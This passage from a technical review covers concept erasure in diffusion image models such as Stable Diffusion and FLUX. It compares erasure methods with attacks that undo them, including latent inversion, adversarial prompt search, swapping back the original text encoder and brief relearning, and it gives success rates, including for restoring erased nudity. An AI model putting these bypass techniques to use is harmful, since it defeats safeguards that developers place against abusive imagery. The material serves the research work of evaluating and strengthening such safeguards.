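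As an extreme case, suppose a denoiser has learned nothing and always predicts zero noise. Each inversion step then only multiplies the latent by $a_t/a_{t-1}$, and the whole inversion multiplies it by $a_T$, where $T$ is the last step. If $a_T$ is 0.1, a value of 0.5 shrinks to 0.05. Generation then multiplies it by ten, which restores the original value, so the model reproduces the church perfectly even though it has learned nothing about churches.

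Xiang and colleagues found something similar in practice when they inverted pictures on a U-Net with random, untrained weights and checked what it generated from the resulting noise.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style | One celebrity's face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DDIM inversion | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA with a noised starting picture | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

Every success in this table is a false positive, because the network had never learned any concepts. *TINA* used the same procedure, so its conclusion that success proves the visual knowledge persists was too strong. M-ErasureBench uses standard inversion and has no such control, so its figures above 92% are open to the same doubt.

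TINA+ deals with the problem by checking the length of each latent. If a clean latent $z_0$ has $D$ numbers, then after the normal addition of noise its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z_t\rVert^2=a_t^2\lVert z_0\rVert^2+b_t^2D$$

In Stable Diffusion, $D$ is 16,384, so latents near the noise end should have a squared length close to that. The zero-noise model gives a squared length of $a_T^2\lVert z_0\rVert^2$, which is far too small. The untrained U-Net also produced latents that were far too short. TINA+ penalises such latents during its search. It starts from a slightly noised copy of the picture because the first steps are unreliable.

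This correction removed the false positives without changing the results on erased models much. For Van Gogh's style, the success rate went from 70% with TINA to 60% with TINA+ against ESD, from 70% to 68% against AdvUnlearn, and from 44% to 46% against STEREO. Those successes do not seem to have depended on collapsed paths.

An earlier attempt to meet the objection used likelihood. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, argued that a model has forgotten a concept only if no likely starting noise produces a good picture of it. Generation normally starts from a standard normal distribution, so they could calculate the negative log-likelihood of any starting noise $z$ with $k=16{,}384$ numbers:

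$$-\log p(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi)+\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

For random noise, this is about 23,248, with a standard deviation of about 91. A lower value is not automatically better. A latent made entirely of zeros has the highest likelihood of all, but the model never sees one in training and draws poor pictures from it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of values:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,N)}$$

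$E$ contains the values for inverted pictures of the erased concept, $R$ those for unrelated photographs, and $N$ those for random noise. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the values in one set would have to shift to match the other. If erasure pushed a concept into an unlikely region, $d$ should be high.

Erasure mostly left $d$ almost unchanged. For churches, $d$ was 2.06 in the unedited model, 2.00 after ESD, 2.02 after AdvUnlearn and 1.78 after SalUn. A classifier recognised 96% of the churches regenerated by the unedited model and by each of the seven erased ones. For tench, $d$ was 0.52 before erasure and 0.42 after ESD. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that a value below 1 means the model did not really forget the concept, but the unedited model also scored below 1 for tench, so only the change from that model is informative.

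Identical results across so many edits could mean either that none of the edits removed anything or that inversion succeeds regardless of what the model retains. Rusanovsky and colleagues gave the model each picture's caption during inversion, which should have let the text-side edits take effect, but their more precise inversion method apparently compensated for those edits.

Like the check in TINA+, the likelihood formula can also miss a faint copy of the picture in the pattern of a latent of normal length, because it depends on $z$ only through its length. One of Rusanovsky and colleagues' own results suggests that this happens. They found ten different starting noises for a single picture of a tench, with an average cosine similarity of 0.31. Independent random noises of this size would have a similarity of about zero, so the ten had something in common, most likely the picture.

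They did test one picture that no model should have learned, a church cut into small squares and shuffled. They inverted it on a model from which churches had been erased. The negative log-likelihood was about 23,890, seven standard deviations above the average for random noise, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. The reconstruction was also much worse, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels against about 26. So inversion does depend on whether a picture is natural by the model's standards, but this is far from showing that inversion requires the model to have learned churches in particular.

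The test of TINA+ lacks a control, which would be a good image model trained without the concept. An untrained network cannot draw anything, so TINA+'s failure on it is only weak evidence that it would fail on a network that has learned towers, walls and windows but not churches. Such a network might well complete a church from a faint copy.

Two observations suggest that the denoiser's weights do contribute something specific. When TINA failed to recover Van Gogh's style from STEREO, the pictures kept their composition but lost the brushwork and colours, as if the noise had supplied the layout and the model could no longer supply the style. Models edited with VisualErase draw other subjects well, yet TINA+ recovered no Van Gogh pictures from them. However, that edit trains the model to avoid the style, which is different from never having learned it. TINA+ has ruled out the crudest false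 positives, and its results make it likely that most of these edits left visual knowledge of the concept in place. Its success rate does not measure how much of that knowledge remains.

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, avoid the objection by using ordinary random noise, which cannot contain a picture. They took nudity-related prompts that had seemed safe with a benchmark's fixed starting noise and changed only the noise. The concept returned in up to 55% of pictures, depending on the erasure method. The model still received the prompt, so this does not test what it can draw without text. But it means that a test with one starting noise per prompt can make an edit look much safer than it is.

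### Defences that act on the image

Komaei Koma and colleagues respond by changing how the developer trains the edit. Their method generates pictures from random noise, uses a classifier to estimate how clearly each one shows the concept, and gives the clearest ones the most weight in the erasure loss. Across four erasure methods, it reduced how often nudity returned with new noise by 67.2% on average.

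IRECE, the defence that Weng and colleagues propose with M-ErasureBench, changes the latent during generation rather than the model's weights. At one early step, it uses the cross-attention weights for the concept's name to find where in the latent the object is forming. It replaces that region with fresh random noise and lets the erased model continue. For pictures inverted on the erased model with an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the concept's reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to about 54.5% for UCE.

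The benefit varied greatly between objects. With ESD, the rate for trucks fell from 90.7% to 9.3%, but the rate for automobiles fell only from 98.0% to 62.7%. IRECE also has to act at the right time, because it disrupts the whole picture if it acts too early and leaves traces of the object if it acts too late. Like guidance and output filters, IRECE is a separate component, so anyone able to invert pictures on the erased model's weights could also switch it off. It is more useful to a company that runs the model itself and accepts pictures from users.

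VisualErase (October 2026) puts the defence into the weights. The developer first makes pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and one with the same scene but without it. For Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues turned 100 paintings into 1,000 realistic versions with the same layout. Training adds noise to the original picture, as usual, but asks the model to predict the noise that would lead to the other one. With $z^{\text{src}}$ for the original latent and $z^{\text{ref}}$ for its counterpart, the target is

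$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}=\frac{z_t^{\text{src}}-a_t\,z^{\text{ref}}}{b_t}$$

Suppose one number is 1.0 in the original picture and 0.5 in the counterpart, the picture and noise have weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and the added noise is 0.2. The noised value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.92. Ordinary training would teach the model to predict noise of 0.2, which gives 1.0 when removed. VisualErase teaches it to predict (0.92 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 ≈ 0.87, which gives 0.5. The model learns this target both with the picture's prompt and with an empty one. Another loss keeps its predictions for the counterpart pictures close to those of the original model.

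Five prompt-based attacks failed completely against VisualErase on Van Gogh's style, as did TINA+ and learned words. FID rose only from 14.0 to 14.7. For a celebrity's face, TINA+ succeeded in 6% of attempts, compared with 100% against the unedited model. The same group developed TINA+ and VisualErase, and none of the attacks was designed with VisualErase in mind. The published tests cover a style, a face and nudity, but no objects such as churches.

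Xiang and colleagues also trained different parts of the denoiser with the same objective, so this is one of the clearest tests of how an edit's location affects its resistance to an attack that doesn't use text. The success rates are for Van Gogh's style.

| Trained part | Weights (millions) | Searched prompt | TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention keys and values | 19.2 | 2% | 46% | 21.1 |
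| All cross-attention projections | 44.0 | 0% | 2% | 17.4 |
| All self-attention projections | 49.6 | 6% | 0% | 14.2 |
| Both kinds of attention | 93.5 | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |
| Everything outside cross-attention | 815.4 | 2% | 0% | 14.5 |
| All linear and convolutional layers | 859.3 | 0% | 0% | 14.4 |

Only the first row stands out. UCE rewrites the key and value matrices, which always receive the same 77 vectors when the prompt is empty, so training them can only replace one fixed set of keys and values with another. Also training the other cross-attention matrices, which process the image, lowered TINA+'s success from 46% to 2%. Part of that improvement may come from training twice as many weights.

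The training objective mattered at least as much. When Xiang and colleagues trained both kinds of attention, TINA+ still succeeded in 66% of attempts if they used only the pictures' prompts, but in 2% if they used only the empty prompt.

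## Undoing an edit by changing the weights

The attacks described so far use the erased model as its developer released it. Someone with the model files can also alter them, either by restoring an original part or by training the model on the erased concept again, which researchers call relearning.

### Putting the original part back

Let $\tau$ be the text encoder and $G$ everything after it, so that the whole model is $F=G\circ\tau$. An encoder edit replaces $\tau$ with $\tau'$ and leaves $G$ alone. Swapping the original encoder back in gives

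$$F'=G\circ\tau'\;\longrightarrow\;G\circ\tau=F$$

which is the original model. The attacker needs no training and no pictures of churches. If the developer also edited the denoiser, that second edit stays in place.

Encoders are easy to swap because many models share them. Farashah and colleagues moved encoders edited with TEA for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX.1-dev, where they still suppressed nudity without further training. An attacker can also undo an edit by replacing the edited encoder with the original, since Stable Diffusion's original CLIP encoder is public.

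To undo a denoiser edit, the attacker would need the original denoiser. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 that is also public, so an attacker can download the unedited model, and no edit at any location prevents this. The experiments matter for models whose developers release only an edited version. Suppose a company trains a new denoiser to work with CLIP and removes churches from the model before release. Anyone could undo an encoder edit exactly by restoring CLIP's public weights, but nobody outside the company would have the original weights needed to undo a denoiser edit this way.

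UCE is a partial exception. It multiplies every key and value matrix by the same matrix $M$, so if $M$ has an inverse, $W_{\text{old}}=WM^{-1}$. An attacker who knew the developer's lists of concepts and the weight $\lambda$ could calculate $M$ and reverse the edit, apart from rounding errors. Edits made by training, such as ESD, have no such formula.

Users can't change a model's weights through a website that accepts only prompts, so an encoder edit keeps its advantage against searched prompts, and it doesn't matter that the encoder can be replaced. In an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the edit restrains only people who leave the encoder unchanged. A service that lets customers train the model on their own pictures still carries some risk, because they might bring a concept back on purpose or by accident.

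### A few minutes of retraining

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested how easily a denoiser edit can be reversed without the original weights. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which UCE or ESD had erased one of ten objects and retrained them in two ways. One was DreamBooth, a personalisation technique that changes the denoiser's weights to tie a rare word to a small set of example pictures. It also trains on pictures of a broader category to limit damage to the rest of the model.

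The second method reverses ESD. With $c$ for "church" and $c^*$ for the anchor "building", it trains the prediction for "church" towards

$$\epsilon(z_t,c^*)+\gamma\,[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object.

| Model | Before retraining | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, church | 4.8% | 74.5% | 40.5% |
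| UCE, church | 25.0% | 76.0% | 78.5% |
| ESD, average of ten objects | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE, average of ten objects | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The unedited model scored 77.0% for churches and 74.9% on average, so reversed ESD restored the ESD models completely. In Liu and Zhang's test on a consumer graphics card, retraining for cassette players took about four minutes with DreamBooth and about six with reversed ESD.

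Reversed ESD recovered more from the ESD models and DreamBooth recovered more from the UCE models, so the results don't show that one location is easier to retrain than the other. Liu and Zhang also don't specify which ESD variant they used for erasure. DreamBooth sometimes made recognition worse, lowering it from 68.5% to 15.0% for golf balls in the UCE model.

The formula for reversed ESD doesn't specify whether the original or the erased model supplies the predictions. It was probably the original, because an ESD model's own response to "church" points away from churches, and strengthening it would suppress them further. In that case, the retrained model copied the concept from a model that still had it, so its full recovery is little evidence of what the edit had left behind. DreamBooth avoids this problem, but it trains the model on pictures of the object.

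The results for painting styles are harder to interpret. After DreamBooth, the ESD model's CLIP similarity for Caravaggio's style was 0.971, over four times the unedited model's 0.226.

### Relearning from six pictures

In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) started from only six pictures of the erased concept. Their method, MemoRa, uses the erased model to run generation partly backwards from these pictures, blends the resulting latents and generates a larger set of 33 pictures. It then trains a small LoRA module for the denoiser in about 15 minutes. They tested the models with 50 ordinary prompts per object, chosen because the unedited model had drawn the object correctly each time.

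| Method | Edited part | Church, before → after | Parachute, before → after | Garbage truck, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | Modules added to the denoiser | 44% → 86% | 26% → 74% | 4% → 24% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 14% → 76% | 6% → 82% | 2% → 50% |
| SalUn | Denoiser | 10% → 66% | 8% → 86% | 2% → 52% |
| EraseDiff | Denoiser | 6% → 54% | 4% → 54% | 6% → 22% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0% → 18% | 2% → 6% | 0% → 8% |

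ScissorHands, which changes the weights most sensitive to the concept, stayed at 2% or below for all three objects. But it also damaged the model badly. After it erased churches, the model's FID was 106, compared with 17 for the unedited model.

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, where a concept returns quickly, from long-term forgetting, where it doesn't. They put ESD in the first group and AdvUnlearn in the second, and conclude that AdvUnlearn replaced the original knowledge. That conclusion doesn't fit the location of the edit, because AdvUnlearn changed only the text encoder and the denoiser could still draw churches exactly as before. MemoRa retrained this intact denoiser and left the altered encoder in place, so the denoiser had to learn to draw churches from the wrong vectors. Polowczyk and colleagues didn't try putting the original encoder back, which would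 have restored all the pictures without training.

Van Gogh's style returned much less than the objects did. The classifier's recognition rate for the style rose from 16% to 28% for ESD and stayed at 6% for AdvUnlearn. Polowczyk and colleagues nevertheless judge from sample pictures that the style is easy to recover, and suspect that the classifier fails to detect it in some images where it has returned.

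### Training on other subjects

A concept can also return when nobody is trying to restore it, as *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) warned. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) report that erased concepts return even after training on general or unrelated prompts.

*The Illusion of Unlearning* took models from which golf balls had been erased and trained them on ten other subjects in turn, including golf clubs, tennis balls, frisbees and piano keyboards. Each subject had 50 generated pictures, and a classifier removed any that contained a golf ball. Its supplement reports that recognition of golf balls then changed as follows, compared with 98% for the unedited model.

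| Method | Before training | After four subjects | After ten subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 54% |
| SalUn | 0% | 35% | 46% |
| MACE | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| UCE | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Receler | 0% | 0% | 4% |

When the weights were changed, edits to the cross-attention projections were more stable than deep edits, the reverse of the result with learned words. The same was true for dogs, whose recognition rate rose from 18% to 100% with ESD but only from 0% to 5% with UCE. The claim that erased concepts revive is therefore too broad when applied to objects erased with UCE or Receler. But UCE was less stable with Van Gogh's style, where recognition rose from 31% to 53%.

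A likely reason for the difference lies in how training changes a projection matrix. One step of ordinary gradient descent adds

$$\Delta W=-\kappa\sum_j g_j\,c_j^\top$$

where $\kappa$ is the step size, $c_j$ are the text vectors in the training prompts, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output for $c_j$. For the text vector $c$ of "golf ball", the output changes by

$$\Delta W\,c=-\kappa\sum_j g_j\,(c_j\cdot c)$$

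Prompts about frisbees therefore affect the output for "golf ball" only as far as their text vectors overlap. ESD-u edits layers that process every training picture, whatever its caption, so training on other subjects is more likely to undo the edit. George and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the edits also differ in their training objectives.

### Training a model to resist relearning

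Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, try to make relearning slower and more damaging to the model. During erasure, their method simulates an attacker by training a temporary copy of the model on the erased concept. It then measures how the copy performs and adjusts the released weights so that the same training would work less well. A developer can combine the method with an existing edit such as ESD or UCE.

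Let $L_f$ be the model's error on pictures of the erased concept and $L_r$ its error on pictures it should keep, with gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$. One step of relearning changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta-\kappa g_f$. Meta-unlearning minimises

$$L_{\text{meta}}=-L_f(\theta')-\zeta\,[L_r(\theta')-L_r(\theta)]$$

where $\zeta$ is a weight. It rewards a high error on the concept after relearning, and a rise in the error on the pictures to keep. For a small step, this is approximately

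$$L_{\text{meta}}\approx-L_f(\theta)+\kappa\lVert g_f\rVert^2+\kappa\zeta\,g_f\cdot g_r$$

The middle term favours a small gradient, so each step of relearning achieves less. The last term favours gradients that point in opposing directions, so the model gets worse at related subjects as it relearns the concept.

Suppose $g_f=(2,0)$, $g_r=(1,1)$ and $\kappa=0.1$. One step lowers the error on churches by about 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and the error on related subjects, such as towers, by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If meta-unlearning changes the gradients to $(1,0)$ and $(-1,1)$, the same step lowers the error on churches by only 0.1 and raises the error on towers by 0.1.

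Gao and colleagues measured relearning on Stable Diffusion 1.4 models edited to remove nudity. The table gives the share of test pictures in which a detector found nudity. For the unedited model, that share was 97.2%. ESD-f trains the whole denoiser, including cross-attention. Both ESD rows use strength 3.

| Edit | Before relearning | After 50 steps | After 300 steps | Before, with meta-unlearning | After 50 steps, with meta-unlearning | After 300 steps, with meta-unlearning |
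|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 3.5% | 26.8% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 26.8% |
| ESD-f | 6.3% | 32.4% | 55.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 33.1% |
| UCE | 16.9% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 1.4% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| RECE | 4.9% | 16.2% | 22.5% | 4.2% | 7.0% | 13.4% |

Meta-unlearning slowed relearning but didn't prevent it. Most of the protection for ESD-u was gone after 300 steps, and the tests stopped there, so an attacker who trained for longer might recover more. The damage to related subjects also partly wore off. In one example, the relearning model first lost the ability to draw a person, then regained it at lower quality.

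Meta-unlearning was better at preventing the erased concept from returning by accident. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on pictures of harmless subjects such as dogs and houses, the nudity rate rose from 16.9% to 26.8% with ordinary UCE, but only from 1.4% to 4.2% with meta-unlearning. Adding meta-unlearning to UCE made image quality slightly worse, raising FID from 17.6 to 19.2.

Gao and colleagues also erased two cartoon characters and two painters' styles from SDXL. In their sample pictures, all four returned after brief retraining of the ordinary ESD models but not of the meta-unlearned ones. Gao and colleagues give no success rates for these four erasures.

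The two ESD rows are a fairly direct comparison of location because they share an objective and a strength. Relearning brought back more of the concept when the edit included cross-attention (55.6%) than when it left cross-attention out (33.8%). Perhaps ESD-f made part of its change in cross-attention, where retraining could easily reconnect the words with the concept. But the objective mattered as well, since UCE and RECE both edit the key and value projections in cross-attention, and RECE held relearning to 22.5%, below either ESD edit.

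No published test shows whether an edited encoder can resist relearning. In their study of TEA, Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who change weights and leave resistance to relearning for future work. Even if an encoder resisted relearning perfectly, someone could still replace it with the original.

### Retained knowledge or fast learning

Liu and Zhang, like Polowczyk and colleagues, interpret quick recovery as evidence that the concept was still in the model. But as with Concept Inversion, the example pictures may have taught the model the concept again.

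Polowczyk and colleagues try to rule this out with a test on nudity. Retraining the erased models on pictures of one sex also restored nudity in pictures of the other, including details the training pictures didn't show. This is better evidence that the models retained the knowledge than if retraining had restored only what the pictures showed, although the erased models still produced some of those details before retraining.

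As with TINA+, a clearer test would be to take a model trained from the start without the concept and retrain it and the erased model on the same pictures for the same number of steps. If the erased model reached 76% and the other only 20%, most of the recovery would come from what the edit had left behind. If both reached 76%, the result would show only that churches are easy to learn. None of these studies of image generators includes such a model, probably because training one is expensive. A cheaper but weaker control would be to teach the erased model an unfamiliar building of similar complexity and compare how quickly it learns that building with how quickly it relearns churches.

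Image classifiers take less compute to train, which makes this kind of control more practical. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study how forgotten examples return after further training. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports that a classifier's hidden features can still separate the classes it has supposedly forgotten, and a linear classifier trained on those features recovers nearly the original accuracy. Changing only the final layer was enough to hide a class from the output. Even this evidence needs the control, because features learned from other classes might separate a class the network had never seen.

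For image generators, the golf-ball experiment comes closest. After training on pictures screened to exclude golf balls, the ESD-u model went from drawing golf balls in none of the test pictures to drawing them in 54%. A few golf balls may have slipped through the screen, but the same training raised UCE's rate only to 11% and Receler's to 4%, so the pictures probably taught the models little about golf balls. The ESD-u model must have retained much of what it needed to draw them. UCE's low rate doesn't show that its edit removed more, since learned words brought back most concepts from UCE models.

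## Models without separate cross-attention layers

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt enters the denoiser only through cross-attention. Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models have no separate cross-attention layers and don't rely on CLIP alone. A developer therefore has to make the edit elsewhere, and an attacker can't simply reuse methods built for CLIP.

### Joint attention

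Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, introduced the design of Stable Diffusion 3. Its denoiser is a transformer that divides the latent into 2 × 2 patches and treats each patch as a token, alongside the tokens of the prompt. Text and image tokens have their own weight matrices but share one attention operation. With $c_j$ for the vector of a text token and $h_l$ for that of an image token, the output at image location $i$ is

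$$o_i=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}a_{ij}\,W_v^{\text{text}}c_j+\sum_{l\in\text{image}}a_{il}\,W_v^{\text{image}}h_l$$

The attention weights for text and image together sum to one, so more weight on the picture or on other words leaves less for "church".

Text tokens also attend to image tokens. After the first block, the vector for "church" contains information about the partly denoised image, and it changes from block to block and from step to step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, by contrast, every cross-attention layer receives the same vector for "church" at every step. Esser and colleagues also trained a transformer with ordinary cross-attention, which the joint design clearly outperformed.

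FLUX starts with 19 blocks of this kind, called dual-stream blocks. These are followed by 38 single-stream blocks, in which text and image tokens pass through the same weights.

These models therefore have no distinct set of cross-attention projections to edit. The nearest equivalent is the set of query, key and value matrices for text tokens in the dual-stream blocks. Extending such an edit to the single-stream blocks would also change weights that process the image. This design is especially awkward for UCE because its formula assigns a new output to a fixed text vector, but only the first block receives the text encoder's vectors directly. Even there, the model rescales them according to the step number.

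### Several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 encode each prompt with two CLIP models and with T5, a language model trained only on text. The CLIP models also produce a summary vector for the whole prompt, which every block uses to rescale its features. In FLUX, CLIP supplies only this summary, and T5 supplies all the word vectors. The summary reaches the denoiser without passing through the text query, key and value matrices, so an edit to those matrices doesn't change it.

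During training, Esser and colleagues randomly dropped the output of each of the three text encoders from 46.3% of the examples. If the encoders were dropped independently, the denoiser received all three encodings in about 15% of examples and none in about 10%, so it learned to work with any subset. When people compared pictures made with and without T5, they preferred those made without it 50% of the time for appearance, 46% for following the prompt and 38% for rendering text.

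This flexibility makes an edit to T5 alone easier to bypass. Anyone who controls the software could replace T5's output with zeros and use the unedited CLIP models to represent the church. TEA avoids this problem by training all three encoders.

The evidence on CLIP's importance in FLUX is mixed. Lee and colleagues edited only FLUX's CLIP encoder with HiRM and more than halved the success rate of Ring-A-Bell prompts. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimising CLIP embeddings had a negligible effect on FLUX's pictures. Both results could be true if changing CLIP's summary vector can disrupt a concept but can't restore one that has been erased.

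### EraseAnything and EraseAnything++

EraseAnything (2025) was the first erasure method designed for FLUX, and *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) extended it. Both use a link between words and parts of the image that remains in joint attention. Each text token has a column in the attention map that shows how strongly each part of the image attends to that token. Setting the column for "soccer" to zero removes soccer from the picture, but misspelling the word in the prompt produces different tokens and brings it back.

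EraseAnything therefore trains the model instead. It adds small LoRA modules to the text query and key matrices in the dual-stream blocks and leaves the value matrices unchanged. The modules amount to less than 0.01% of FLUX's 12 billion parameters.

One loss adapts ESD to FLUX, which predicts a velocity instead of noise. The velocity, $v=\epsilon-z_0$, points from the clean latent $z_0$ to the noise $\epsilon$. The training target is the same as in ESD, with predicted velocities in place of predicted noise.

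A second loss is the sum of the attention to the concept's tokens. Training shuffles the words of each prompt so that the edit doesn't depend on the word's position. A third loss limits side effects by preserving the predictions for other concepts. A fourth extends the edit to synonyms by making the concept's attention pattern less like those of its synonyms and more like those of unrelated words. A language model chooses the unrelated words because distances between T5 vectors are a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

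EraseAnything++ adds a limit on the harm that each training step may do. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_p$ the gradient of the preservation loss. The weights move in the direction $-d$, where

$$d=g_e+\lambda g_p,\qquad \lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{-g_e\cdot g_p-\varepsilon}{\lVert g_p\rVert^2}\right)$$

and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated harm. Suppose $g_e=(2,0)$, $g_p=(-1,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Then $\lambda=0.975$ and $d=(1.025,\,0.975)$. With a step size of 0.1, the erasure loss falls by about 0.205 instead of 0.4, but the preservation loss rises by only 0.005 instead of 0.2. To avoid calculating two gradients, Fan and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from changes in the preservation loss.

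They compared the methods on 4,703 prompts that can lead to inappropriate pictures, and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found.

| Method on FLUX | Body parts detected | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 28.07 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 |
| AdvUnlearn | 203 | 22.37 | 29.13 |
| EraseAnything | 199 | 21.75 | 30.24 |
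| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 |

Both versions of EraseAnything suppressed nudity about as well as the strongest alternatives and did the least damage to other pictures. The count of detections is a crude measure, since armpits, bellies and feet account for 62% of those in the unedited model. Results can also carry over poorly from one design to another. UCE barely changed the CLIP score for everyday captions on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but lowered it by more than six points on FLUX. Jiang and colleagues left UCE out of their own tests because it distorted FLUX's pictures badly.

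EraseAnything++ improves only slightly on the original EraseAnything. For ten everyday categories, including cars, dogs and towers, a CLIP-based score for the erased object fell from 12.5 to 12.4. Prompts with synonyms scored 18.6 with both versions, so synonyms still brought back more of the object than its name did.

DVE instead leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the velocity during sampling. According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), DVE applies the correction only where the predicted velocity points towards the erased concept.

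### Attacks on erased FLUX models

Jiang and colleagues calculated Ring-A-Bell's concept direction from 50 pairs of prompts and looked up the nearest words in the vocabularies of the CLIP and T5 text encoders. CLIP's nearest words were closely related to the concept, while T5's were unrelated words such as "matter", "taking" and "leader". CLIP was trained on images with captions, so its vectors reflect how the things that words describe look in pictures. T5's vector for a word depends more on the surrounding sentence.

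T5's output contains up to 256 × 4,096 numbers, about 18 times as many as CLIP's 77 × 768. On FLUX, UnlearnDiff takes more than 20 minutes to search for a single prompt. These obstacles make the search harder, but an effective prompt may still exist.

Jiang and colleagues attacked several erased versions of FLUX with 109 prompts associated with nudity. ConceptPrune erases concepts by removing selected neurons. "Rewriting" means that a language model rephrased the prompts, and ReFlux is the attack Jiang and colleagues developed.

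| Attack | Unedited | Ablating Concepts | MACE | EraseAnything | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 32.1% | 30.3% | 29.4% | 10.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 40.4% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 11.9% |
| Ring-A-Bell, enhanced | 65.1% | 44.0% | 40.4% | 42.2% | 20.2% |
| Rewriting | 67.9% | 73.4% | 60.6% | 71.6% | 40.4% |
| UnlearnDiff | 100% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 82.6% | 64.2% |
| ReFlux | 100% | 87.2% | 85.3% | 89.0% | 72.5% |

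Ordinary Ring-A-Bell prompts worked no better than the original prompts on most of these models, but the enhanced version did. UnlearnDiff seems much stronger, but it often produced distorted pictures that the detector still flagged. Rewriting prompts in fluent English avoids the mismatch between CLIP and T5 because both encoders can process it. Rewritten prompts succeeded slightly more often against EraseAnything than against the unedited model, so the edit gave no measurable protection against them.

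ReFlux is a relearning attack, which assumes the attacker has the model files and can train the weights. It trains small modules on the text query and key matrices, the same ones that EraseAnything edits, to restore attention to the concept's tokens. Maximising that attention alone ruined the pictures, because a token's share of attention can approach one but never reach it, so the training kept pushing the underlying scores higher. ReFlux therefore limits the change, strengthens the model's response to the concept and tries to preserve everything else. The attacker trains once per concept and can then use ordinary prompts.

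The attack also brought back harmless concepts erased with EraseAnything. For the ten everyday categories, a CLIP classifier's recognition rate rose from 25.4% to 95.3%. In a test of painting styles, a classifier's top three predictions included Picasso for 14% of pictures before the attack and 74% afterwards. For Van Gogh, the figure rose only from 2% to 28%. These tests have no baseline from unedited FLUX, so the low rate for Van Gogh may mean either that the edit resisted the attack or that FLUX rarely imitates his style well enough for the classifier to recognize it.

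ReFlux recovers the concepts by retraining only a small part of FLUX, which suggests that the rest of the model could still draw them. It doesn't retrain the value matrices or the weights for image tokens, so it is less able than DreamBooth to teach the model a new object. It is unsurprising that FLUX could still draw the concepts after EraseAnything, because that edit also left those weights unchanged.

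Jiang and colleagues argue that all existing erasure methods on FLUX work by suppressing attention to the concept's tokens. Their attention maps show this for EraseAnything, ESD, Ablating Concepts and EAP, which trains adversarially to preserve other concepts. But Jiang and colleagues had moved the ESD and Ablating Concepts edits to the query and key matrices because training the value matrices was unstable. Edits to only those matrices can act only by changing attention, so the result partly reflects where they placed the edits. ConceptPrune works differently and resisted the ReFlux attack best, although it also suppressed the concept most before any attack.

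EraseAnything++ fared little better than EraseAnything against ReFlux, which succeeded in 86.2% of attempts. In Fan and colleagues' own results, Ring-A-Bell, for example, succeeded in 22.9% of attempts against EraseAnything++ and 11.0% against ESD-x, which contradicts their claim that EraseAnything++ had the lowest rate for every attack. The improvement they report against UnlearnDiff, from 71.6% with EraseAnything to 68.8% with EraseAnything++, is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues had measured 82.6% for EraseAnything. The 71.6% matches the earlier figure for rewriting, so Fan and colleagues may have taken it from the wrong row.

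### Stronger edits or unadapted attacks

A low attack success rate on a newer model can reflect the model or the attack as much as the edit. In tests by Farashah and colleagues, three sets of standard attack prompts succeeded on average in 92.58% of attempts against unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 42.79% against unedited Stable Diffusion 3.5. The rates for two of the sets imply that the models received different numbers of prompts. The third set, MMA-Diffusion, allows a cleaner comparison and shows a similar gap, succeeding in 93.2% of attempts on version 1.4 and 43.3% on version 3.5.

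The encoders may explain part of this gap, since the attack prompts came from work on CLIP-based models. The training data is another likely cause, because Esser and colleagues removed sexually explicit pictures before training Stable Diffusion 3. That filtering wouldn't make churches or painting styles harder to produce, so the low rate for nudity may not extend to them.

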